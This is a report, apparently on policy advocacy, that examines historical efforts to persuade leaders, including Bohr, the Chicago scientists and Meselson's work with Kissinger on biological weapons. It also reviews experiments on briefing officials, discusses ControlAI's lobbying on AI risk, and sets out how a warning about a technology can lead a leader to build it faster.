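For a while after the war, scientists did help draft policy. Early in 1946 the State Department asked a panel of consultants to design a system for controlling atomic energy. Oppenheimer, the only member who understood the subject well, taught the others and wrote most of the plan. Under the plan, an international authority would own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a weapon, while countries kept peaceful uses such as power stations.

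Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress liked, to present the American proposal at the United Nations, and let him alter it. Baruch removed the Soviet Union's veto over punishments and made a survey of Soviet resources the first step, before the United States gave up anything. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan that required the destruction of all atomic weapons within three months. In December 1946, ten countries voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe note that Baruch's appointment surprised the scientists, who had no effective response because none of them belonged to the small circle around Truman.

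Even so, Zaidi and Dafoe do not blame the failure on poor advocacy. They call it overdetermined, meaning that removing any one of its several causes would not have changed the result. American commanders thought they could not defend Western Europe without the bomb. Stalin was fully committed to building his own after August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". Soviet leaders would have seen inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a threat to the survival of their state. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer and better-informed policymaking would have saved the plan. They can imagine it succeeding only in a very different world, for instance one in which Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945 and his successors had been more accommodating.

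If even a perfectly persuaded Roosevelt would have failed to get an agreement, Bohr's failure is weak evidence about his methods, although Burja and Lerangis treat it as evidence that prestige and access do not work. We can learn more from it about his choice of request, because the benefit he wanted depended on a man he had no way of approaching.

The argument concerns a treaty, but Roosevelt could have told Stalin about the project without one, given Churchill's consent. He would have given little away, because Stalin had started his own programme in 1943 based on what his spies had found out. It is impossible to know whether telling him would have created any goodwill. The argument also doesn't cover the Chicago scientists, who were asking Truman for something he could have ordered alone. Their obstacle was that nearly everyone around him wanted to end the war quickly and saw the bomb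 as a way to do it. Zaidi and Dafoe themselves warn that the period is a single observation, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome.

### Meselson and Kissinger

Meselson came to the subject by accident. In the summer of 1963 he took a consulting job at the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which assigned him to nuclear weapons in Europe. He knew nothing about them and asked to study chemical and biological weapons instead. On a visit to Fort Detrick, the army's biological laboratory in Maryland, he saw a building about seven storeys high with fake windows. A colonel told him that the army made anthrax spores there because they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Recalling the visit at the age of 94 in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Meselson said he had realised that a very cheap strategic weapon was the last thing the United States should want to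 introduce, since it was one of the few countries that could afford expensive ones.

Meselson thought this argument from American self-interest was unanswerable, but it got nowhere for years. The agency's director wrote to McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, who replied that his staff were too busy. The government first showed real interest after an unrelated event, when the West German defence minister asked for authority to use American chemical weapons stored in his country. The subject went at once to a committee of cabinet members, and officials began to read Meselson's papers. In 1967 he co-wrote a letter, signed by about 5,000 scientists, asking President Johnson for a review of policy.

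Meselson had meanwhile become friends with Henry Kissinger, whose office at Harvard was next to the biology laboratory. They ate lunch in the same building, and Meselson joined Kissinger's arms control seminar in 1966. They complained to each other about their divorces, and Meselson drove Kissinger around at a conference in Europe. After Nixon won the 1968 election and chose Kissinger as his national security adviser, the two ran into each other at Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012) also describes the airport meeting, but in its account Nixon had already asked Kissinger to look into the matter.

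Meselson then planned his campaign like an experiment, with numbered steps on a yellow pad. One step was to stay in close contact with Kissinger. Another concerned Congress, where he first approached the young assistants who drafted speeches and legislation, because they were easy to meet and always looking for material. He also got to know William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, who invited him to brief its members in a classified session.

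Kissinger also told Michael Guhin, the member of his staff who handled the subject, to get to know Meselson. In July 1969 Guhin was one of the 29 people at a private conference on chemical and biological warfare that Meselson co-chaired in Massachusetts. Joseph Slater, president of the Salk Institute, wrote to Kissinger that the group saw no use for biological weapons as an addition to the nuclear deterrent, and that it was very interested in a former United Nations ambassador's idea that the United States renounce them on its own (Slater, 1969). Slater also enclosed Meselson's Senate testimony.

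The conference also asked for a commission of experts and a long public debate before the government announced anything, but it got neither. Kissinger promised Slater that the government would consider his points. The following January, Kissinger apologised to Meselson for not having met Slater's group yet, and two weeks later he had an appointment with Meselson alone.

### How much of it was Meselson

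By then a formal review of chemical and biological policy was under way. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, had asked the White House for it in the spring, and the order went out on May 28, 1969. The dated document list in the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* shows that Meselson's paper on the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using gas and germs in war, followed in September, while the officials he was supplying with material were still writing the review.

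Biological weapons had few defenders. Meselson recalled that Fort Detrick had great trouble finding any branch of the armed forces that wanted to buy its products, because commanders could not predict how many people a given quantity would infect. His recollection can't be taken entirely at face value, since the country did have a stockpile, which took three years to destroy after Nixon ended the programme. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* describes the programme as ending just when 25 years of work had finally succeeded technically. Both accounts can be true, because the weapons could work without commanders wanting them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep their options open, which Meselson put down to a general dislike of giving anything up.

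The public was uneasy too, mostly about chemical weapons. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas trial. In July 1969 newspapers reported a nerve gas leak at an American base on Okinawa. The army was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and critics at home and abroad said this broke the Geneva Protocol. Britain had put a draft treaty banning biological weapons before the disarmament conference in Geneva. Nixon could answer some of these critics by giving up biological weapons, which his generals valued least, while keeping the nerve gas and tear gas.

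On November 25, 1969, Nixon renounced biological weapons and the first use of lethal or incapacitating chemical ones. Meselson telephoned Kissinger that evening. According to a White House record of the call, Kissinger told him his paper had been useful and that it was good to see people inside and outside government working together. "We did it quietly," Kissinger added, and said this had made it hard for opponents to organise. He also complained that whenever his staff did something difficult, liberals blamed them for not going further. Meselson had already told the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* that the decisions were sound. When the *Times* described him as Kissinger's close friend and neighbour, he wrote to apologise for any embarrassment.

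The November decision would probably have come without Meselson, perhaps a little later or in a narrower form, because the defence secretary wanted a review, the services were indifferent, and Nixon stood to gain. The strongest claims for Meselson's influence come from friendly settings. Harvard Magazine's *A celebration of Matthew Meselson* reports that at a symposium for his 88th birthday, the former defence secretary Ashton Carter called him more responsible than anyone in the world for the treaty that later banned biological weapons. Guhin said more specifically there that somebody would quote Meselson in meeting after meeting, and that Kissinger's respect gave Meselson a way to reach the president.

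The evidence for Meselson's influence is stronger on toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Nobody had settled whether they were chemical or biological weapons. In January 1970 Meselson sent Kissinger and a few others a paper called "What Policy for Toxins?", which advised basing the decision on what the country needed rather than on a definition. The paper argued that toxins did not penetrate the skin, so troops needed only a mask, whereas nerve gas forced them into cumbersome suits. A more poisonous toxin might save some tens of tons of munitions a day in a European war, but American forces were using thousands of tons a day in Vietnam. Cheap weapons that covered large areas would mainly help countries poorer than the United States. A toxin programme would also keep the biological laboratories secret, which would make other countries doubt that Nixon had given up germ weapons.

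The last part of the paper covered the president's authority and credibility. Meselson normally avoided politics, but here he quoted a *Washington Post* editorial that said Nixon could "scarcely have renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism". Guhin copied the line into a briefing for Kissinger on February 9.

By Meselson's account, the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep all toxins, Laird wanted to keep those that chemists could synthesise, and the State Department wanted to give up everything. Kissinger recommended the middle course, but Nixon chose the complete ban that month while staying in Florida. Kissinger later told Meselson that only the section on authority and credibility had mattered to the president, who also thought that nobody cared about toxins.

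Most of this comes from Meselson, who decades later reported what Kissinger had told him. Guhin's recollection agrees on the main point, however, and the briefing of February 9 confirms that Kissinger had the line in front of him just before the decision. The State Department already wanted the same thing and a newspaper had written the decisive line, so the introduction to the Statecraft interview goes too far in saying that Nixon ended toxin research because of one man. But Nixon overruled his own adviser's recommendation, and Meselson had brought the line to that adviser. Meselson probably made the difference between a partial ban and a complete one, though on a question that the president considered minor.

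### The cases side by side

| | Bohr, 1944 | Chicago scientists, 1945 | Meselson on biological weapons, 1969 | Meselson on toxins, 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin talks | Demonstrate the bomb or state surrender terms first | Give up the weapons | Include toxins in the ban |
| Gatekeepers | Friends of both leaders | Byrnes, Compton, Groves | Kissinger, a friend | Kissinger and Guhin |
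| What the leader wanted | To keep the secret and the lead | To end the war quickly | A cheap gesture towards peace | To avoid looking inconsistent |
| Officials' view | Few knew; Bush and Conant partly sympathetic | Nearly all for using the bomb | Mostly indifferent; Joint Chiefs opposed | Split three ways |
| Size of the request | A change in wartime strategy | A change in war plans | One unpopular programme | A detail of a policy already announced |
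| Did a rival have to agree? | Yes, for the talks to achieve anything | No | No | No |
| Result | Refusal and enquiries into Bohr | Refusal | Granted | Granted |

The leader's own interests and the attitude of the officials around him fit all four columns of the table, and they also fit Vannevar Bush's success in persuading Roosevelt in ten minutes in 1940. Access does not explain the pattern, since Bohr had more of it than anyone else in the table and still failed. The need for a rival's consent explains only Bohr's case, because Truman could have ordered a demonstration of the atomic bomb without asking Stalin. Nixon's unilateral renunciation had limited effect, since the Soviet Union still ran a large biological weapons programme in secret.

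Four columns, two of them about the same man, are too few to show which factor matters most. Meselson had nearly everything in his favour. He had a friend in the right office, an open review, a weapon that few people wanted and a president who could act alone. Nobody knows how he would have fared without one of these, and he has doubts himself. His advice to people working on other weapons is "Go to the top", but he added that he wasn't sure he could have done it without knowing Kissinger, and that even a very distinguished person usually can't do it.

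Applying lessons from nuclear weapons to AI adds further uncertainty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw such lessons. Critics of the analogy note that AI has uses throughout the economy and that many private organisations develop it. Hatz replies that a precedent can be useful even when it doesn't apply to AI. The most relevant difference here is that private companies build the leading AI systems. An advocate today can therefore approach several people, whereas Szilard had one president to persuade, and no single officer like Groves can hold up every letter. But company heads, unlike Truman and Nixon, have personal fortunes tied to what the advocate is asking them to slow down, because they own a large part of it.

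### What to ask before an approach

Some of the useful questions concern the request and can be settled at a desk, before anyone spends a favour on an introduction.

- If this person says yes, does it happen? Bohr needed Churchill's consent as well as Roosevelt's, and then Stalin's cooperation. An advocate who wants a treaty with China should likewise know who is talking to Beijing before asking for an hour with the American president.
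- What does the leader already want that the request would help to provide? Most of Meselson's toxin paper dealt with military needs and arms control, but by Kissinger's account only the section on the president's credibility mattered to Nixon. An advocate who can't write that section without inventing a motive for the leader probably has the wrong target or the wrong moment.
- Is the request specific enough to sign? Nixon had to put a tick in one of three boxes. Bohr's memorandum offered nothing comparable.
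- Is there a smaller version worth having? The toxin ban mattered less than the main one, but it took one paper and a few weeks.

Others concern the people around the leader, and answering them takes conversations with former staff or with people who have tried before.

- Who will carry the paper, and what do they think of it? Szilard could have worked out that his petition would pass through Groves. If every carrier opposes the request, the advocate needs a different route or should assume that nobody will deliver it.
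- Is somebody already reviewing the subject? An official with a deadline wants well-made material. Meselson had been writing for six years when the review began, and he could send what it needed within months. Advocates on AI can prepare in the same way for the next accident or the next executive order.
- Which insiders agree, and will they put the question? The Interim Committee asked only about ending the war, and the Chicago scientists had nobody in the room to ask about the Soviet Union. The State Department made sure that a complete ban on toxins was among Nixon's choices.
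- Does the route look improper? Bohr went through a judge with no official part in the project, and the leaders began to wonder what else he was telling people. An employee who goes around a manager, or an outsider who depends on a leaked document, runs the same risk.

Two more questions belong in the hearing itself. The first is what the leader will do next, by when, and which member of staff will handle it. Roosevelt spoke warmly to Bohr but committed himself to nothing. If Bohr had asked him to name an official to draft a message to Stalin, he would have learned within days whether the president meant what he said. The second question is what the advocate will say in public if the leader agrees only in part. Kissinger sent Nixon a memorandum listing people who had praised the November decision, along with their compliments. Meselson was on the list, and he had his next appointment at the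 White House less than three months later.

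## What experiments show about changing officials' minds

Nobody can be sure how much Meselson's paper on toxins mattered in 1970, because nobody can see what would have happened without it. Researchers can avoid this problem with experiments, in which they choose at random which officials will get a briefing, an email or a phone call, and later compare their decisions with those of the other officials. If the groups are large enough, friendship and lucky timing affect both about equally, so a difference between them is probably the effect of the message. Researchers have run such experiments on mayors, state legislators and congressional offices, though apparently not on presidents or the heads of AI companies.

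### Briefings from a neutral source

Of the officials in these experiments, Brazilian mayors are the most like heads of government, because voters elect them directly and they decide much of local policy themselves. In 2016, 1,818 of the mayors in the study planned to attend a convention held by a national association of municipalities. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, invited a random 881 of them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Those who attended heard about several trials in which such letters had raised tax payments, and received a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality sent the letters. In the comparison group, 32% did, and attending the session raised this figure by 10 percentage points.

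The 10-point increase is the effect on mayors who attended, but only 37.9% of those invited did, so the invitation raised adoption by about 4 points on average (0.379 × 10). The smaller number is the better planning estimate for an advocate who is still trying to get a meeting.

Some of the 10 points may not be due to the evidence. Mayors may have first heard of the letters at the session, or simply followed a recommendation from an organisation they trusted. But a third of the comparison municipalities already sent the letters, so the idea was not new to everyone. The session also changed what mayors and their tax officials believed about how well the letters work, and the change lasted. Mayors who could not stand for re-election were as likely to adopt the letters as those who could.

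In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) tested briefings in the lower house of an unnamed southern US state. For each of 76 legislators, he randomly picked four of 16 bills meant to help military veterans. A staff member of the Veterans Caucus, a cross-party group, then explained those four bills to the legislator in private, using a printed sheet that covered the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost. Every legislator agreed to a meeting. They cosponsored, or publicly put their names to, 13.5% of the bills the staff member had explained to them and 8.1% of the others.

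In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer says he held these meetings himself on the caucus's behalf. He knew what result he was looking for, so one motivated briefer may account for part of the effect. To keep politics out of the meetings, he told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, and he did not say which politicians or interest groups supported them.

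One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, which its sponsor later corrected. Legislators who had heard a briefing on that bill were 16 percentage points less likely than the others to cosponsor it and 17 points less likely to vote for it. Zelizer singled out this bill afterwards, and one bill is weak evidence, but the result suggests that the briefings informed legislators instead of just encouraging them to say yes. Advocates who explain a proposal honestly should therefore expect some listeners to notice its faults.

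Information also spread between colleagues. Most members of this house share an office suite with one or two others, usually friends from similar districts. After adding data from a second year, Zelizer estimated that a briefing raised cosponsorship by 4.5 points if only the legislator heard it, 3.5 points if only the officemate did, and 11.8 points if both did, which is more than the two separate effects combined. The officemate's influence appeared only on bills that reached the full house, so legislators seem to consult one another when they have to decide. Officials in Nixon's government similarly quoted Meselson's papers to one another in meetings.

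### The same facts from a lobbyist

In the second year, a lobbyist gave briefings too. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, describe him as a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who knew many of the members and had interviewed some of them on a public-access television show. He met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list in person and gave them the same kind of information that the caucus's staff member gave others. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he explained to them, 26.7% of those the staff member explained, and 16.3% of those neither had explained to them.

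Part of this contrast arose by chance, because two bills that were popular anyway came up unusually often in the staff member's briefings. After adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues estimated the staff member's effect at 4.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1, and the lobbyist's at −1.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate, and researchers usually want an effect to be at least about twice its standard error before they treat it as real. By that standard, the second year alone is not enough to show that the staff member had any effect, or that he did better than the lobbyist. The case for neutral staff rests mainly on the first year's larger experiment, in the same house and on the same subject.

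Camp and colleagues ran three more experiments in a northern state, where a college's in-house lobbyist and the president of a trade association emailed about 200 legislators on student aid and grants to colleges. They asked the legislators to tweet their support, and a randomly selected group also received research on the issue.

- In 2016, legislators tweeted support in 2.9% of cases without the research and 1.4% with it.
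- In 2017 the lobbyist repeated the experiment and sent the research by post as well as by email. The figures were 3.4% without it and 2.4% with it.
- In 2018 the trade association's president wrote only to the selected legislators and left the rest alone. Nobody in either group tweeted.

These were weak tests of whether lobbyists persuade anyone in private, because so few legislators tweeted at all, but they make a large effect on public statements unlikely.

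Camp and colleagues note that their lobbyists came in after the contents of the bills were largely final. Lobbyists may have more influence while legislators are still drafting, or with the few people who control the agenda. Two earlier experiments they summarise suggest that factors other than expertise matter. In one, lobbying legislators' staff raised legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staff member out to dinner instead of making the case in the capitol building. In the other, a phone call from an interest group's employee did not change legislators' support for the group's bill, though calls from constituents may have.

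Political donations help people get meetings with senior officials. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted 191 members of Congress to cosponsor a ban on a chemical. The group asked each office to meet about a dozen local members, all of them political donors. It described them as donors in its emails to a random third of the offices and as constituents in its emails to the rest. A member of Congress or chief of staff agreed to meet 12.5% of the groups described as donors and 2.4% of those described as constituents. About half the offices in each group granted some kind of meeting, so the label affected who attended from the office.

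The percentages come from eight offices out of 64 and three out of 127, so the exact ratio is uncertain, though a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. The experiment provides little evidence about persuasion, because only nine legislators cosponsored the ban during the study and the share who did so was the same in both groups. For AI safety advocates, the main lesson concerns counter-lobbying, because companies and investors who want faster development can afford to donate much more.

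### What voters want

Legislators need votes, so learning what voters think might influence them. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans around a special session of the state's legislature in 2008 and sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators then voted more in line with their constituents than the other half did. It remains unclear whether they passed the information to colleagues, as Zelizer's legislators did. Coppock reanalysed the data to find out, but other researchers later found a mistake in that analysis, and the corrected results indicate that the experiment was too small to detect such an effect.

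A much larger attempt to inform legislators failed. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, offered 2,346 legislators an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Only 11% looked at it in the first of two studies and 2.3% in the second, and those who looked were no better afterwards at judging what their constituents thought. Timing and effort may explain the difference, since the New Mexico legislators received the results during a session in which they had to vote, while those offered the dashboard had to look up the information themselves.

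Messages from voters have had some of the largest effects. In New Hampshire, emails from constituents raised legislators' support for smoke-free workplace bills by an estimated 20 points on critical votes (Bergan 2023, *Ask the expert*). *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) describes an experiment in Michigan, where a coalition wanted the state to require schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm telephoned constituents, explained the bill and connected willing constituents to their legislators. Legislators who were due to receive calls were 11 to 12 points more likely to vote for the bill than those who were not.

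The researchers aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls per legislator, and the number made no difference. Bergan suggests that state legislators rarely hear from constituents, so a few calls are enough to have an effect. He expects smaller effects on prominent and divisive issues. Company heads have no constituents, but their employees have some similar power because they can quit.

### How officials weigh evidence

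Hjort and colleagues studied beliefs more closely in a separate experiment with 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors. Each official used a tablet to estimate how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. The researchers then offered to sell them the result of a real trial, and on average the officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see it. Those who saw it generally moved their estimates towards the trial's finding, and moved further if the trial was large, but about a quarter did not change their estimates. On average, the officials showed no tendency to favour results that matched what they already believed. However, the researchers measured these beliefs only minutes later, and the officials risked nothing by changing an estimate on a tablet.

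Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found more bias in similar experiments with policymakers and people who work on development programmes. Participants paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was, and changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad news. Hjort and colleagues found little sign of this bias towards good news, so it may depend on the people or the topic. If powerful leaders share it, a warning about AI would change their beliefs less than an equally well-supported promise of growth.

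Martin Baekgaard and colleagues gave Danish local politicians simple figures on user satisfaction with two service providers and asked which had done better. When the labels showed that one provider was public and the other private, politicians misread the figures more often if the correct answer conflicted with their views on privatisation. This kind of bias is called motivated reasoning. Politicians given more evidence relied on their prior views even more, although the researchers had expected more evidence to overcome the bias.

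The difference in topic may explain why the Danish politicians were biased and the Brazilian mayors were not. Privatisation divides parties, while few politicians have a public position on how much a preschool programme raises test scores. Early American policymaking on AI seemed to have bipartisan support, but Schiff (2025), in *How new issues become polarized*, raises the question of whether that will last. Politicians are probably easier to persuade before their party has taken a position.

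Officials also judge the person making the argument. Bergan and two colleagues asked local officials across the United States to rate the writer of an imaginary email about the minimum wage. Officials who disagreed with the email thought its writer less informed, less sincere and less representative of the community. Summarising a study improved officials' ratings of how well the writer understood the issue, and did so more than claiming to have read a lot about it. It did not lower their opinion of the writer in any other respect. These ratings don't show whether the email would persuade officials, who can respect a writer's knowledge and still refuse the request.

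Druckman, Kang and colleagues (2023) corrected American legislators' mistaken beliefs about the other party, and the legislators became less willing to support undemocratic practices (*Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices*). A company head who wrongly assumes that no rival would slow down might respond to a similar correction, though nobody has tested this.

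Joshua Kertzer pooled 162 comparisons in which researchers had given the same experimental treatment to political elites and to members of the public, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences between the two groups. Since advocates can rarely test their arguments on presidents, this supports testing a briefing on other people first, especially to find out whether they understand it. The finding does not show how one unusual person with a fortune at stake will react.

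### Belief backfire

Belief backfire happens when an argument strengthens the belief it argues against. The idea became popular after Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010 that some American conservatives who read a correction became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. If backfire were common, briefing a sceptical leader would be dangerous.

Replications seldom find a backfire effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 topics with more than 10,000 participants. They chose divisive issues where backfire seemed most likely, but concluded that none of the corrections reliably caused it. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock also found no backlash in three large survey experiments. These participants were members of the public, but experiments on officials had similar results. The Brazilian officials' beliefs did not become more polarised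 on average. The Danish politicians misread evidence, which is different from changing their views in the opposite direction to it.

These are averages, so a few people may move the wrong way without the average showing it. But when an advocate is deciding whether to approach someone, belief backfire should be only a small part of the estimated chance of backfire. A leader is more likely to ignore a warning, or to believe it and then do something the advocate did not want.

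### Officials and AI

No experiment published by December 2026 appears to have tested whether an argument about catastrophic AI risk changes an official's beliefs or decisions. Surveys are more common but still few. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which covers surveys from 2022 and 2023, mentions only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, a survey of 690 local officials.

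*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the closest experiment. In late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or growing competition between the United States and China. Others gave neutral facts and a fact sheet, and a comparison group received only basic information about the think tank. All of the emails included an invitation to a webinar.

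In Schiff and Schiff's experiment, legislators who were emailed a story were 30% more likely to engage, either by clicking on a link or by signing up for or attending the webinar. Expert facts worked equally well. Emails about social and ethical effects did as well with both parties as emails about the economy and geopolitics. Legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI law engaged more, which fits the view that a first briefing is the most useful. The 30% is a relative increase on a small number of clicks, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed.

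The most detailed account of briefing politicians on extinction risk is *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (leticiagarcia, 2025), by a policy adviser at ControlAI. Between late 2024 and May 2025, the adviser briefed more than 70 parliamentarians from several British parties. Roughly a third sat in the House of Commons, a third in the House of Lords and a third in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. More than 80% knew little about AI beyond occasional use of tools like ChatGPT. MPs said they often heard from technology companies about the benefits of AI and were glad to hear from someone about the risks.

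One in three of the parliamentarians went on to publicly support ControlAI's campaign, which acknowledges the concern that AI could cause human extinction and calls for regulation of the most advanced systems. Others had told the group at the start that no politician would endorse such strong wording. The group also began meeting with congressional offices in the United States.

It is harder to say what policy changes followed. ControlAI wants an independent regulator that would license the training of the largest models and could prohibit the development of superintelligence. British ministers had promised to give the country's AI safety institute a legal basis, and ControlAI was still asking them in its meetings to keep that promise.

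The adviser credits several methods:

- Cold emails worked better than expected, and persistent, polite reminders annoyed nobody.
- A 2023 statement that extinction risk should be a global priority was more convincing than the adviser's own word, because Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies had signed it.
- Politicians needed phrases they could repeat to constituents, such as "AI is grown, not built".
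- Polls and newspaper articles showed that the public cared. Politicians often asked to keep the articles.
- Meetings with staff were a safe place to try new arguments, since staff asked more questions and gave franker feedback.

The adviser also warns that parliamentarians are polite, and so judges a meeting by what they do afterwards, such as offering an introduction. This is sensible advice, but the account describes what ControlAI did without testing how well it worked. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of these politicians would have supported the campaign after a short email. People who accept a 45-minute meeting about AI are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the invitation, and the account doesn't report how many ignored it. The adviser kept changing the pitch, so we can't tell from the results which parts of it worked. News about AI was also changing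 quickly, which could have influenced the politicians. ControlAI could learn more with little extra work by listing politicians, briefing a random half first, and counting the supporters in both halves before approaching the rest.

One reader of the account worried that if politicians act so readily after a briefing, lobbyists who can offer more attractive incentives should be able to get even more from them. Any group can copy ControlAI's method, and its advantage may shrink as more do.

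### From hundreds of legislators to one leader

The requests in these experiments were small.

| Experiment | What the official had to do | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hjort and colleagues, mayors | Adopt a cheap tax reminder letter | 10 points more among those who attended |
| Zelizer, staff briefing | Cosponsor a bill for veterans | 5.4 points more |
| Camp and colleagues, lobbyists | Cosponsor a bill or post a tweet | None detected |
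| Bergan, calls in Michigan | Vote for a bill with little publicity | 11 to 12 points more |
| Schiff and Schiff, emails on AI | Click a link or join a webinar | 30% more engagement |

Delaying a training run would be a far greater sacrifice for a company head. Hjort and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out whether information has the same effect on difficult and expensive policies. In the invented example earlier in the report, an advocate who had secured a hearing had a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) of getting a leader to act. That is close to the effect of a 45-minute session on mayors, but their policy cost almost nothing and had few opponents, so 9% is probably too high for a request that demands a greater sacrifice.

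The experiments also left out the people who matter most to targeted persuasion. Zelizer excluded party leaders and the caucus chair. In the northern state, Camp and colleagues excluded the party leaders because the lobbyist needed to be sure of contacting them, so contact with them could not be randomized. Their last experiment also excluded important committee leaders. The lobbyist evidently thought a few leaders mattered more than the rest, but the experiments did not test whether he influenced them.

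A few phone calls may have told a Michigan legislator something new, but a president already gets advice on AI from ministers, donors, company heads and foreign governments. Camp and colleagues discuss the "piranha problem", a statistical argument named after the idea that many piranhas cannot share a small pond. If lobbyists, party leaders, voters and newspapers each had a large and consistent effect on the same decision, a politician's positions would swing wildly, so most messages must have little effect most of the time. The more people a leader hears from, the less an advocate should expect from one more meeting.

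Averages are also hard to apply to one person. A 10-point effect means that about one in ten mayors who attended the session adopted the letters because of it, and the rest would have done the same thing without it. An advocate with only one president to persuade may be dealing with someone whose decision won't change. A quarter of the Brazilian officials did not change their estimates at all.

The experiments may understate what a skilled advocate can do, because researchers had to give everyone in a group much the same message to know what they were testing. An advocate with one target can spend months learning what that person cares about, choose when to approach them, and return with answers to their objections. Experiments have not measured how much this preparation adds. Knowing the legislators personally was not enough for the veterans' lobbyist to persuade them, but he was explaining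 four randomly chosen bills and could not pick ones each legislator would like.

### Messenger, message, length and request

The evidence favours a messenger who works inside the leader's institution and has no obvious stake in the answer. An outside advocate can often do more by giving that person good material than by presenting it directly. It also helps if someone else the leader trusts has heard the same case, since legislators in Zelizer's research responded most when their officemate had also heard a briefing. The evidence for both points comes mainly from one house of one state legislature, on bills that were broadly popular.

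The message should include specific evidence and its source. Schiff and Schiff found no reason to prefer facts to stories, so an advocate can use whichever the leader is more likely to remember and repeat. Officials may also respond to risks to their reputations. Nyhan and Reifler sent state legislators letters warning that fact-checkers could damage them, and those legislators later received fewer negative ratings for accuracy. An advocate should also state a proposal's costs and weaknesses before someone else finds them.

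None of these experiments compared a short briefing with a long one. The briefings that worked were a 45-minute session with a printed summary and a private meeting based on one-page sheets. One-page sheets that lobbyists emailed did not work, so a short document is not enough without a conversation or a trusted sender. Sending more of the same seems to add little, as in Michigan, and extra evidence can give a motivated reader more to misinterpret, as in Denmark.

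The request should be something the official can do alone, soon and cheaply, and it should arrive when a decision is due. Asking a company head for a safety test before one release is close to what these experiments tested, though the stakes are higher. The experiments offer almost no guidance on asking for a long pause or a treaty.

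## When a warning leads a leader to build the technology

Leaders rarely respond to an argument by believing the opposite, but an advocate can fail even when the leader believes all of it. Acceleration backfire happens when a warning convinces a leader that a technology is powerful, and the leader builds it faster as a result. A warning contains two claims, that the technology is powerful and that it is dangerous. A leader may act only on the claim about power, because a rival could get that power first.

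Some simple algebra shows when this is likely. Suppose a leader expects a gain G from building the technology first and a loss L if a rival does. The technology also does expected damage D, which the leader suffers whoever builds it. If the leader holds back, the rival builds it with probability r. Assume that only the first builder matters. Building is then worth G − D and holding back is worth −r(L + D), so the leader does better by building whenever

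G + rL > (1 − r)D

Let G and L both be 1. A leader who thinks the rival will probably not build (r = 0.2) holds back if D is more than 1.5. A leader who is nearly sure the rival will build (r = 0.9) holds back only if D is more than 19, because the damage will probably come anyway. A warning tends to raise G, L and D together, and a warning that mentions a competitor raises r too.

The problem is worse if leaders think they would build more safely than the rival. If a leader expects their version to do half the damage of the rival's, the condition becomes G + rL > (0.5 − r)D. Once r is above 0.5, the right-hand side is negative, and a more frightening warning gives the leader more reason to build. The model leaves out the rival's reaction. If the leader starts building, the rival may hurry, and both may then take more risks.

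### Einstein's letter

The most famous warning of this kind, Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, began as an attempt to keep uranium away from Germany. German scientists had announced nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in early 1939, and Leo Szilard feared that Germany would buy the uranium that Belgium mined in the Congo. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017), he approached Einstein because Einstein knew the queen of Belgium, and Einstein dictated a draft to the Belgian ambassador. Szilard then spoke to Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt's, who advised writing to the president as well and promised to deliver the letter in person.

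Szilard turned the draft into a letter to Roosevelt about atomic bombs. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project* quotes the letter's prediction that one bomb, exploded in a port, "might very well destroy the whole port". Einstein thought Germany was supporting nuclear research and urged the United States to do the same.

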